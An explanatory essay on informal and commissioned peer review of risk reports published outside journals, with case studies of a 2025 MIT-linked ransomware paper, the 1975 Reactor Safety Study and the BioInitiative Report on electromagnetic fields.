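# Informal peer review and the credibility of technology risk reports published outside journals

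## Peer review and the reviews that replace it outside journals

Peer review is the assessment of research by experts who did not write it, usually before publication. In the best-known form, a journal editor sends the manuscript to outside experts, called referees, and can refuse to publish it. But much of what governments and the public read about risky technologies is published outside journals, by companies, institutes, governments and campaign groups. Librarians call such work grey literature. Some of these reports get no outside check. Others are reviewed by colleagues whom the authors invited to comment, or by a body that the company under review chose. There have been long disputes over such reports on nuclear power, pesticides and wireless devices. Similar disputes have now reached artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies that build AI systems also write many of the documents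 on their safety.

How much trust a report published outside a journal deserves depends on who checked it and what that person could do about a bad draft. Readers often guess at both, sometimes wrongly, as they did with a 2025 working paper on AI and ransomware.

### The ransomware paper

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of the ransomware attacks of 2023 and 2024. The paper is dated April and numbered in the working paper series of Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research programme at MIT's business school. Two of the four authors worked there, and the other two worked at Safe Security, which sells an AI-driven platform for measuring cyber risk. By September the figure was in the news. Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, an item for the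 site Dataconomy, credited it to the business school alone in the headline and named Safe Security only in the text.

Siegel and colleagues based the 80.83% figure on which groups used AI, not on evidence about individual attacks. They labelled eight criminal groups as users of AI and counted all 2,272 attacks by those groups as AI attacks, from 815 by LockBit and 548 by RansomHub to 74 by FunkSec. They then divided 2,272 by 2,811, which they gave as the total number of recorded ransomware events. This method counts all of a group's attacks that year as AI-driven, even if the group only once used a chatbot to polish a phishing email.

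The total of 2,811 is also odd, because it exactly matches the sum of the 2024 figures in the paper's later table of ten "AI-associated" groups. Unless that is a coincidence, the 80.83% is eight groups' share of the attacks by those ten, and the total leaves out every other ransomware group. The remaining two groups, Play and Medusa, are also in the table of AI-associated groups, so by that table the share would have been 100%. The table also shows that the counts are for 2024 alone, whereas the summary applies the percentage to two years.

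The footnotes cite advisories from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as evidence that four of the eight groups (LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta) used AI. *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025), an article for the software-security firm Socket, reports that none of these advisories mentions AI. The four groups account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or three quarters. For Akira, the footnote cites a web page about attacks that the group was "poised to unleash" in 2025, after the period in question. Only FunkSec, which made 74 attacks, has a cited source whose title calls it "powered by AI". Siegel and colleagues also cited a Microsoft post and a list on the code-sharing site GitHub for a longer table of 29 groups, but their explanation of how a group got into that table breaks off mid-sentence.

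Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of these groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" on the social network Mastodon. The paper cites a CISA page for its claim that the REvil gang used AI to set ransom demands, but Beaumont wrote that CISA never said this. He also complained that the paper treats Emotet, malware that the authorities dismantled years ago, as AI-driven. The authors were a little more cautious than that, crediting Emotet with "AI-like features", but they did so in a list of what AI-powered ransomware can do. Gooding compared the 80% figure with that year's threat reports from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and from the telecoms company Verizon. Both describe criminals writing phishing emails with AI, but neither has evidence of AI-driven ransomware on anything like this scale. Ransomware gangs may well have used AI in those years,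 and may have used a good deal more of it since, but the paper had no way to establish whether they did.

The authors had ties to Safe Security beyond those shown on the title page. Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board*, an undated web page, lists Michael Siegel, the paper's first author and the director of the MIT programme, among the firm's advisers. Safe Security's *Business operations and technology leader Suja Chandrasekaran joins SAFE’s Board of Advisors* describes the firm's algorithms as "co-developed with MIT". The paper recommends AI-driven risk quantification, which Safe Security sells, and cites a post on the firm's website in support. It has no statement of conflicts of interest, meaning financial, professional or personal ties that could bias an author's or reviewer's judgement. Most of the MIT programme's money comes from member companies, which, according to Cybersecurity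 at MIT Sloan's *Join us*, pay $45,000 a year and may comment on its research. The paper does not disclose whether Safe Security was a member. Gooding thought the arrangement "isn't inherently unethical" but objected to the silence about funding and review. That seems the right complaint, since a vendor's employees may know a lot about ransomware, but readers need to know who they are.

After the criticism, MIT Sloan took the paper off its site and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Siegel confirmed that a revision was under way and said the main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. The second point is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which presents the measurement as done. The school also gave its own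 article on the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, a more neutral title and an editor's note explaining that references to the paper had been removed, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. The press called the paper "withdrawn", although MIT said only that it was being "updated". The "recent reviews" look very much like the public criticism itself, since the paper names nobody who reviewed it before publication.

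### What happens at a journal

Most journals follow much the same steps. Authors send manuscripts to an editor, who rejects some at once as off-topic or plainly weak. The editor sends the rest to referees, usually two or three people who know the subject and have no stake in the result. Each referee writes a report that lists problems and recommends a decision. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it, or asks for a revision, in which case the authors change the text and answer the referees point by point, sometimes over several rounds. The referees only advise, but because the editor can reject the paper, the authors have to deal with objections they would rather ignore.

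Alam and Patel (2015) explained in *Peer review*, an editorial in *BMC Medicine*, that the journal's editors choose referees for their reputation and their expertise in the subject and methods. They conceded that the assumption that such people also review well was untested. An editor's rejection applies only to that journal, so authors can send the same manuscript to another.

Referees judge a manuscript by what is written in it. They are unlikely to detect fabricated data, and they do not usually check the raw data or rerun the analysis, though a few journals employ people to run authors' code. In the one trial that timed them, at the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*), referees spent an average of 117 minutes on a manuscript if they had received training and 109 if they had not, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of such trials. That would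 have been enough time to ask Siegel and colleagues what "AI-enabled" meant, or to add up a column of ten numbers, though it is less certain that a given referee would have done either.

### What referees catch

Researchers have tested whether peer reviewers catch errors by planting some in papers. Godlee and others did this in 1998, and Schroter and others published a larger experiment in 2008 with reviewers from the *BMJ*. They put nine major and five minor errors into three reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients get a treatment. A later article, *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, gives the number of reviewers as 607, and another, *Keep calm and carry on*, reports that between 418 and 522 of them examined each paper. On average, a reviewer found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors.

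A single reviewer found about 30% of the errors, but a journal uses several reviewers. If every error were equally easy to find and the reviewers worked independently, two would together catch about half of the errors and three nearly two thirds. The real shares are probably lower, because experts are likely to overlook the same errors. However, a referee who finds three major errors may recommend rejection and stop looking, so the low count does not mean that a paper this bad would have been accepted.

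*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Training does not seem to help much. The review of trials that reported the two-hour figure pooled four trials, with 616 reviewers, and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, though the trials' results differed considerably and the margin of error was wide. Nearly all of this evidence comes from medicine, and referees in computer science or security could be better or worse.

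Comparing preprints with their published versions can also show what a journal adds. A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post on a public server before a journal has finished reviewing it. *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles* measured what share of the details a reader needs appeared in the text. Journal articles from 2016 included 5 percentage points more of these details than preprints on bioRxiv, a biology server (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 8.6), and preprints gained 4.7 points by the time they were published in a journal. The gain did not depend on the journal's prestige.

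Completeness is a modest thing to measure, and a reader cares more about whether the results hold. The COVID-19 pandemic produced a lot of material on that:

- In *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, 65 of 119 preprints (55%) differed substantially from the journal version in at least one respect. The result for the trial's main outcome changed in 33 of them (28%). The conclusion changed in two.
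- In *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*, 29 of 139 studies (21%) had important changes in their results between versions, and 33 (24%) had a changed conclusion in the abstract.

The two studies differ more on changes to conclusions than on changes to results. This may be partly because 91 of the 139 studies had more than one preprint version, and the count includes changes between preprint versions. The two teams may also have used different standards for what counts as a new conclusion. For the 2022 mpox outbreak, *An evaluation of the preprints* rated preprints and published versions about equal in quality, which was generally low, and found three changes that reversed a study's conclusions.

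Not every change between a preprint and its published version is due to referees. Authors may post preliminary results and later publish the final ones, as *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19* points out, or improve the text after comments from readers. Comments are rare, though. The same article cites a study in which fewer than 10% of bioRxiv preprints received any, and a third of the comments came from the preprint's own authors.

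A larger gap in this research is that it leaves out preprints that every journal refused, because they have no published version to compare. *A guide to preprinting for early-career researchers* cites a study in which two thirds of bioRxiv preprints appeared in a journal within two years. Presumably some of the other third were slow, some were abandoned, and some were rejected because they were weak. The comparisons measure what revision adds to accepted papers, but not the effect of refusing weak ones, which most reviews outside journals have no power to do.

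### Reviews without an editor

Several kinds of review replace journal peer review for reports published elsewhere, and people use the word "reviewed" for all of them. They differ most in who picks the reviewers and who can stop a bad report from being published.

| Kind of review | Who picks the reviewers | Who can refuse publication |
|---|---|---|
| Journal peer review | The editor | The editor |
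| Informal peer review (invited readers) | The authors | Only the authors |
| Institutional review | The institute that issues the report | The institute |
| Expert panel | The government or body that convenes it | The panel or the convening body, depending on the terms |
| Commissioned outside review | The company or government that asks for it | Whoever the agreement names |
| Internal company review | The company | The company |
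| Audit | Usually the audited company, sometimes a regulator | The auditor can withhold its approval, but not stop the company's report |

Review by invited readers depends on the authors' good faith, because the authors can ignore even extensive objections. Unlike other reviewers, the members of an expert panel write the report themselves, so someone else still has to check it. An audit compares a company's conduct or claims with criteria set in advance, and is only as good as those criteria.

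Commissioned review is the kind that matters most for AI. A government or the organization whose work or product is being assessed requests the review, with or without payment. For example, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviews some AI companies' reports on the risks of their own models. The agreement may give the company a veto over publication, or it may let the reviewer publish whatever it concludes. It can also give the reviewer access to the company's internal data, so the reviewer sees more than a journal's referees would.

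Institutional review can be serious. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the most urgent work in AI security. Like the ransomware paper, it was written by a research institute, here RAND, together with people from firms that sell what it recommends. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI systems, and two of those three founded it and hold equity. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The paper ranks specifications for testing AI security by simulated attack second for cost-effectiveness and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh for importance, and Irregular offers both services.

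The paper opens by disclosing all of this. The disclosure statement lists the recommendations that could bring Irregular business and adds that its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the ranking. RAND gave the statement to its reviewers before they began, required them to disclose their own ties, and asked them whether the method could systematically favour the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Few journal referees get such pointed instructions. The statement does not name the reviewers or report what changes they asked for, so outsiders have to take RAND's word that the process worked. Even so, the disclosure shows readers of Gekker and colleagues where to be suspicious, whereas readers of the ransomware paper had to find Siegel's advisory post on a company's website.

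### How a report comes to look refereed

Nobody at MIT claimed that a journal had refereed the ransomware paper, but readers assumed it had been peer reviewed, which Gooding blamed on the university's name. The series number, footnotes and list of 84 references also helped by making the paper look like scholarship. Some of those references were to official advisories, which lent a government agency's authority to claims the agency had not made.

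Thanking well-known people in a paper can have the same effect. A second paper from MIT, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery and Product Innovation*, by a doctoral student in economics, acknowledged two prominent professors, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, in a footnote. Researchers on AI and science discussed it extensively, although no refereed journal had published it. The two professors state in MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* that they developed concerns about the paper's validity and took them to the university, which held a confidential internal review. Readers can infer from an acknowledgement that somebody had contact with the authors or the draft, but not what that person thought of it. Careful authors say so, as Gekker and colleagues do when they note that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse everything in the paper.

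A count of experts is easy to misread in a similar way. Gekker and colleagues drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry and government, who supplied and ranked the priorities. A different group reviewed the paper, and a news story that mentioned only "more than 20 experts" would not distinguish the contributors from the reviewers.

Preprint servers give each manuscript a permanent number and often a journal-like layout, which makes it hard for people outside the field to tell a preprint from a published article. Staff may screen out spam and obvious nonsense, but they do not referee the manuscripts.

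Once a newspaper or a ministry has quoted a finding, later writers can cite the newspaper or the ministry without asking who checked the original. The 80% figure had already reached the news when it was criticized, about half a year after the date on the paper. Preprints had a wider effect during the pandemic, when they increasingly shaped policy as well as public opinion, according to *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*.

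### Why AI developers publish outside journals

AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, publish most of their safety findings themselves, in documents such as the system card, which comes out with a new model and gives its test results. There are ordinary reasons for this, though it may sometimes also be a way to avoid peer review.

The most obvious reason is time. A system card is useful on the day people start using the model, and journal review takes months at best. A third of the bioRxiv preprints mentioned above had not appeared in a journal after two years. Developers replace their leading models much faster than that, so a refereed assessment would often describe a model that few people still use. Medical researchers also chose speed over prior review when they turned to preprints during the pandemic.

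Confidentiality is a harder obstacle to journal review. The evidence for a claim about a model's safety may include training methods that competitors want, records of how staff use the model inside the company, or test questions about weapons that are too dangerous to publish. A journal's referees would need to see this material to judge the claim, and its readers would expect to see at least some of it. Unpaid, anonymous referees with two hours to spare would also struggle to test a large AI model, because testing it takes computing power and the developer's cooperation.

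So the lack of a referee is no evidence that a developer's report is wrong, especially since a referee's approval would be only weak evidence in its favor, given how referees did with the planted errors. A developer that needs speed and secrecy can still get some kinds of outside review. Before releasing a model, it can show a reviewer confidential material under an agreement and let the reviewer publish a verdict that leaves that material out.

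## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and the review that cost it its endorsement

Nuclear engineers had trouble finding qualified outside reviewers long before AI developers did. In the early 1970s, many of the Americans who could check a calculation about reactor accidents worked for the nuclear industry or for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. So when the AEC wanted to estimate the danger from reactors, it commissioned the study itself and did most of the work at its own headquarters.

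In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a very bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The AEC polled experts, who put the odds at around one in a million per reactor per year, but it admitted that nobody knew the exact figure. By the 1970s some AEC officials hoped to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the Reactor Safety Study when the NRC was created in January 1975.

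The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its report number, WASH-1400, involved 60 people plus consultants and cost about $4 million. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, directed the work from the summer of 1972, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day. Around ten of the staff were AEC employees, and most of the others came from national laboratories and contractors such as Boeing. Rasmussen reported directly to the commissioners, which kept the AEC's licensing staff from steering him. In its instructions to him, the AEC said it expected imprecise results and asked for the range of uncertainty as well as the estimates.

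Rasmussen's team published a draft in August 1974 and asked for comments from federal agencies, environmental groups, critics of nuclear power, reactor manufacturers and utilities. The team received about 90 letters and answered them in a new appendix. Few journal articles get that many readers before publication, but this was still informal peer review, and the team decided which objections to accept.

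### Event trees and fault trees

US commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a core melting, so the team had no meltdowns to count. It instead estimated the probability of a meltdown by combining the probabilities of smaller failures, such as stuck valves and failed pumps, which engineers had seen often enough to count.

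An event tree starts from one failure and works forward. Suppose a cooling pipe bursts. The emergency cooling either works or fails, and if it fails, the core melts. A fault tree works backward from a failure to its causes, which gives the probability for each branch of the event tree. Suppose the emergency cooling has two pumps and needs only one of them, so that it fails only if both pumps do. If each pump fails once in 100 attempts, and independently of the other, both fail once in 10,000. With one burst pipe every 1,000 reactor-years, this sequence would melt a core once in 10 million reactor-years. (These numbers are invented.)

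If two pumps each fail once in 100 attempts, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if one pump failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as a fire in a shared cable duct, both fail about once in 1,000 attempts, and a meltdown that requires both failures becomes ten times as likely. Engineers call this a common cause failure. In March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was still working on the study, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several supposedly independent safety systems at once.

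### The executive summary

The full report was nearly a foot thick, and most people who read any of it read the executive summary, 12 pages written largely as questions and answers for the public. The summary put the chance of a core melt at "about one in 20,000 per reactor per year", or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors that the AEC expected by about 1980. The range for this estimate appears separately, in notes under the charts several pages earlier, as "factors of 1/5 and 5 on probabilities", which means the rate could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year.

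The summary relied much more on comparisons. It gave an individual's chance of dying in a year as 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles, 1 in 100,000 from air travel, 1 in 2 million from lightning and 1 in 5 billion from accidents at 100 reactors. It rated a reactor accident that killed 1,000 or more people about as likely as a meteor strike on a US population center that killed as many.

These comparisons count only people who would die soon after the accident. A footnote discloses this and explains that nobody had comparable long-term figures for other kinds of accident. That is a fair reason, but most deaths in a severe reactor accident would come later. The worst case in WASH-1400 was 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 fatal cancers over 50 years, according to *All About Meltdowns*, a page by the anti-nuclear Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility. The executive summary includes the 3,300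 prompt deaths, with odds of about one in a billion, but its table of cancers stops at a milder accident, with odds of one in a million and 170 cancers a year.

Rasmussen's team also wrote that the consequences would be smaller than earlier studies had led people to believe. That was true of a typical core melt, from which the team expected less than one early death. But its worst case of 3,300 deaths was almost the same as the 3,400 in Brookhaven's 1957 study, and the main change was in the estimated odds of such an accident.

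The study team stated that it had not judged whether the risk was acceptable, but others used the study to make that judgment. Fairewinds, an advocacy group critical of nuclear power, writes that the federal government treated WASH-1400 as "definitive proof" of safety. It makes this claim on its page for *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), the Union of Concerned Scientists' book-length attack on the study. The NRC's own reviewers later found instances of the same misuse. Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, particularly about the summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed a committee to review the study.

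### The Lewis committee

Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California at Santa Barbara, chaired the seven-member committee. The NRC asked it to clarify what WASH-1400 had and had not achieved, assess the outside comments and the study team's replies, study the state of such methods, and recommend whether regulators should use them. As members, the NRC chose some past critics of the study, some defenders and some people new to the dispute. The NRC had issued the report and also paid for the review, but Lewis wrote that the commissioners never tried to influence the committee's work.

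Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called WASH-1400 a "conscientious and honest effort" and its method sound. They wanted the NRC to use event trees and fault trees more, and faster. WASH-1400 had already made some reactors safer by identifying a valve problem as the largest contributor to their meltdown risk, which their operators then dealt with. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could establish.

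The committee was harsher about the numbers, and its most striking example concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they enter the core. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighboring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred takes the other rods with it, all three fail once in a million. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean:

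√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion

The ordinary average of the same two numbers is about one in two million, some 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They also cited a later, better analysis by NRC staff that put the shutdown system's failure rate at only four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate, so that estimate was not absurd despite the bad method.

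Another example came from the team's appendix on the Browns Ferry fire. Four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours, and the team wanted to know how likely they had been to fail sooner, when the reactor needed them more. The team assumed that the valves failed at random and put the chance at 63%. In fact, the valves ran on compressed air, and the air had run out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

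The team had also applied its detailed study of two reactors to 98 others without widening the uncertainty range. It had probably underestimated common cause failures, and its case for neglecting fires and earthquakes did not convince the committee. On the other hand, it had given operators little credit for improvising in an emergency, as they did to save Browns Ferry. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. They were sure that the factor of 5 was too small, but declined to supply a better one. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he had no reason to think Rasmussen's group had misstated the risk in either direction, but that it had "greatly understated the uncertainty".

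### The summary and the ninety letters

Lewis and colleagues found that the executive summary described the report poorly. Executive summaries usually give officials the main findings, but Rasmussen's team wrote this one for the public, in what the committee called a "generally soothing tone". The summary did not convey the full consequences of an accident or the uncertainty about its probability. The committee thought the NRC should have published the comparisons with other risks separately, if at all.

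Some reviewers of the draft had anticipated part of this. They repeatedly asked the team to label the deaths in the summary's charts "early fatalities" instead of "fatalities", but the team did not. One company counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and judged that 34 of them remained in the final version. Commenters also worried that a meltdown would contaminate groundwater. The team replied that radioactive strontium would stay well below the legal limit even in a relatively small river. The committee recalculated the concentration using the study's own figures and got ten times the limit.

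Lewis and colleagues blamed the team only in part. They wrote that many comments were not worth attention and that the serious ones got lost among complaints about nuclear power in general. Part of the NRC's staff had responded with something like a "siege mentality". Even a careful reviewer had little time between the draft and the final version, and could seldom follow a calculation through the main report and 11 appendices, which had no index. Circulating a draft widely is a weak check if the recipients cannot reproduce the numbers.

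### Why the error bounds mattered

A country that runs 100 reactors for 30 years accumulates 3,000 reactor-years. If *p* is the chance of a core melt per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 14% when *p* is 1 in 20,000.

| Core-melt rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least one melt in 3,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (low end of the study's range) | 3% |
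| 1 in 20,000 (the study's estimate) | 14% |
| 1 in 4,000 (high end of the study's range) | 53% |
| 1 in 2,000 (ten times the estimate, for illustration) | 78% |

The factor of ten in the last row is illustrative, since the committee gave no figure. But even the study's own range runs from a remote possibility to slightly better than even odds. A government that saw only the central figure could reasonably have assumed a meltdown would probably never happen. If it had seen the whole range, it would have had to plan for one, though a meltdown would not necessarily kill anyone.

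Operating experience could not narrow the range of plausible meltdown rates. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years with the largest commercial reactors and no meltdown. Even at the illustrative rate of 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, the chance of no meltdown in that time was 86%.

The electric utilities' research institute, EPRI, had also reviewed WASH-1400 and largely agreed with the committee, except on the direction of the error. According to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the results were most likely pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than 4. The utilities had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it may still be right. But if the factor of 4 applies to the core-melt rate, the chance of a melt in 3,000 reactor-years could still be as high as 45%.

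### The withdrawal and Three Mile Island

The NRC (1979) responded to the committee on 18 January 1979. According to the NRC's summary of the policy, it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary, which had been in circulation for more than three years, and agreed that the peer review of WASH-1400 had been inadequate. It also accepted the committee's findings, as *TMI-2 Reports Summary* notes. One of these was that nobody should use the study's absolute risk figures uncritically in regulation or public policy.

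On 28 March, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. After an unplanned shutdown, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Little radioactivity escaped. One accident cannot establish the rate of core melts, but it counts against the low estimates. Over the 300 reactor-years mentioned above, the chance of a core melt was 1.5% at the study's rate and 14% at ten times that rate.

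The accident at Three Mile Island also supported WASH-1400 in one respect. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error contributed heavily to the risk, and all three played a part in the accident. Six months earlier, the Lewis committee had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The study was more useful for ranking dangers than for measuring them, but its summary had emphasized the measurements.

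### What became of the method

Engineers kept using event trees and fault trees after the dispute. According to an NRC explainer, the approach, now called probabilistic risk assessment, has a major role in US nuclear regulation, and WASH-1400 was its first full-scope use. The NRC's successor study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants and showed its estimates as ranges on a chart. It included kinds of failure that engineers had recognized less well in 1975, such as leaking pump seals, and new ways to recover from an accident before the core was damaged.

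The NRC also changed its review process. In June 1989, it set up a special peer review committee, under the federal law on advisory committees, to check the methods and conclusions of the draft of NUREG-1150. The Union of Concerned Scientists later criticized risk assessments for assuming that plants always comply with safety rules, although inspectors report more than a thousand violations a year, and that reactor vessels cannot fail, although brittle metal forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close. NUREG-1150 concedes part of this criticism in a note under its chart, advising caution about any estimate below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

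## The BioInitiative Report on power lines and wireless devices

An industry's critics also publish outside journals, and their reports can be as hard to check as a government's. Blackman, Blank and colleagues (2007) argued in the *BioInitiative Report* that power lines, mobile phones and other wireless devices damage health at exposures far below the legal limits. The report's alarming summary went further than its chapters, as did the reassuring summary of the Reactor Safety Study.

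The report covers two kinds of electromagnetic field. Power lines and appliances produce extremely low-frequency fields, while phones, phone masts and Wi-Fi emit radiofrequency radiation. Unlike X-rays, neither has enough energy to knock electrons off atoms. But strong radiofrequency radiation heats tissue and strong low-frequency fields induce currents in the body, and most countries' limits are set to prevent those two effects. Many governments take their limits from the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), a nonprofit group of scientists based in Germany. Blackman and colleagues thought much weaker fields could cause leukemia, brain tumors and Alzheimer's disease, among other illnesses.

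### Authors, reviewers and ties

Fourteen scientists and experts in public health and policy wrote the report and posted it on their own website on 31 August 2007. The editors were Cindy Sage, a consultant in Santa Barbara, and David Carpenter, a physician who directed an environmental health institute at the University at Albany. Each author was responsible only for their own chapter. Sage wrote six of the 17 main sections alone, including the public summary, and wrote the policy recommendations with Carpenter.

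The BioInitiative Working Group later issued an update with 29 authors and about 1,800 new studies. In its *Preface* (2012), Carpenter and Sage described independence from governments, existing bodies and industry professional societies as the report's "great strength." That independence also meant that no editor or agency could refuse to publish the report.

The BioInitiative Report went through informal peer review. Sage wrote in 2007 that "another dozen outside reviewers have looked at and refined the Report", but she did not name them there or describe their objections. In a 2014 supplement she wrote that they had "contributed valuable content and perspective", which makes them sound more like helpers than referees.

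The title page of the summary names Sage's firm, Sage Associates, but does not describe its work or clients. Carpenter had led the New York Power Line Project, a research program, in the early 1980s, according to Microwave News' *News Center*. In 2012 he was also an expert witness for two environmental groups in a Quebec case about wireless electricity meters, a technology the update criticizes. The preface to the update lists its authors' degrees and society posts but no consulting or testimony, so a reader would not have learned from it that one editor was taking part in a live dispute about the technology. This does not make the editors wrong, and Carpenter attached a harsh critique of the BioInitiative Report to his own evidence in Quebec.

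Some authors also reviewed their own research. Lennart Hardell, a Swedish cancer specialist, co-wrote the chapter on brain tumors, and in the update he and his co-authors said the evidence came mainly from his group and one other. Someone else should have assessed that literature, even though they may well have known it better than anyone.

### From studies to a limit

The BioInitiative Report began with studies that reported some biological change at exposures too weak to heat tissue. It assumed that such a change would lead to illness if the exposure lasted long enough. It based its proposed limits on the lowest exposure at which anyone had reported an effect, and in most cases set them lower still for safety.

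For power lines, the BioInitiative Report cited studies that found more childhood leukemia at magnetic field strengths of 2 to 4 milligauss (mG), and it proposed a limit of 1 mG for new homes. For radiofrequency radiation, it reported no known effects below a range of 0.05 to 0.1 microwatts per square centimeter (µW/cm²) and proposed a limit of 0.1 µW/cm².

By the time of the update, some studies of people living near phone masts had reported effects at 0.003 µW/cm². Sage divided this by ten, because the studies were too short or had left out children, and proposed 0.0003 to 0.0006. (The division by ten gives only the lower figure.)

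For frequencies between 400 and 2,000 megahertz (MHz), ICNIRP's 1998 guideline set the public limit, in watts per square meter, at the frequency in MHz divided by 200. At 900 MHz, a common mobile phone frequency, the limit was therefore 4.5 watts per square meter, or 450 µW/cm².

| | Power lines (mG) | Phone masts at 900 MHz (µW/cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| ICNIRP | 1,000 | 450 |
| BioInitiative, 2007 | 1 | 0.1 |
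| BioInitiative, 2012 update | 1 | 0.0003 to 0.0006 |

Microwave News' *BioInitiative Group Seeks Tougher Exposure Limits* described the 2007 proposals as "on the order of 1,000 times" stricter than the existing limits. That figure is exact for power lines, but at 900 MHz the factor was 4,500. The update raised the 900 MHz factor to between 750,000 and 1.5 million.

Dividing the lowest harmful dose by a safety factor is ordinary practice. ICNIRP does it, starting from the exposure at which heating becomes harmful. The BioInitiative Report starts from the lowest exposure at which any study reported an effect, and that effect may be a false positive. If 100 teams study harmless exposures using the usual 5% significance threshold, about five will report an effect by chance, and this method would take the lowest exposure among those five as the benchmark. More studies could lower the benchmark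 but never raise it, unless someone first excluded the weak ones.

The BioInitiative Report lists effects that were not statistically significant. Maher (2024), a private individual's submission to an Australian energy regulator, reproduces the report's table of low-intensity effects. One entry, for exposures of 0.005 to 0.04 µW/cm², lists headaches and concentration difficulties with the note "differences not significant, but elevated". The update's chapter on phone masts, where such studies would naturally be assessed, was "not available at press date", according to its table of contents.

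The power-line limit has a similar weakness. Sage called it "biologically-based", but Michael Kundi, who wrote the leukemia chapter, called the 1 mG value "arbitrary at present". He supported it only because many studies had used 1 mG as their reference level.

### Brussels and the journal

*Precaution in Action* (Oberfeld, 2012), a chapter of the update, traces the report's influence on policy. It is a sympathetic account by one of the contributors, but it quotes the official documents at length.

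The European Environment Agency (EEA), an EU body that supplies environmental information, announced the BioInitiative Report on 17 September 2007. The agency had contributed a chapter by its adviser David Gee, based on its earlier study of how governments had ignored warnings about hazards such as asbestos. It admitted that it had no "specific expertise in EMF" (electromagnetic fields). On 26 September, Caroline Lucas, a member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission what it would do about the report and its "endorsement by the EEA".

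Jacqueline McGlade, the agency's director, wrote in November that the BioInitiative Report was "only one of several reports" and that the agency's chapter was about lessons from other hazards. But she thought the evidence was clear enough to justify reducing exposures "where feasible" and reviewing the limits. EMFs.info's *BioInitiative*, a page on an electricity industry site, notes that the agency did not endorse the report's other chapters.

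In September 2008 the Parliament said it was "greatly concerned" at the BioInitiative Report. It called the existing limits obsolete, partly because they took no account of the EEA's recommendations, and asked the EU's Council to tighten them. McGlade described another resolution, passed in 2009, as a call for lower exposures and new limits, and added, "We fully share these recommendations." A reader could easily take the Parliament and the agency for independent authorities, but the Parliament had cited the agency before the agency endorsed the Parliament's recommendations, and neither had checked the studies as a scientific panel would.

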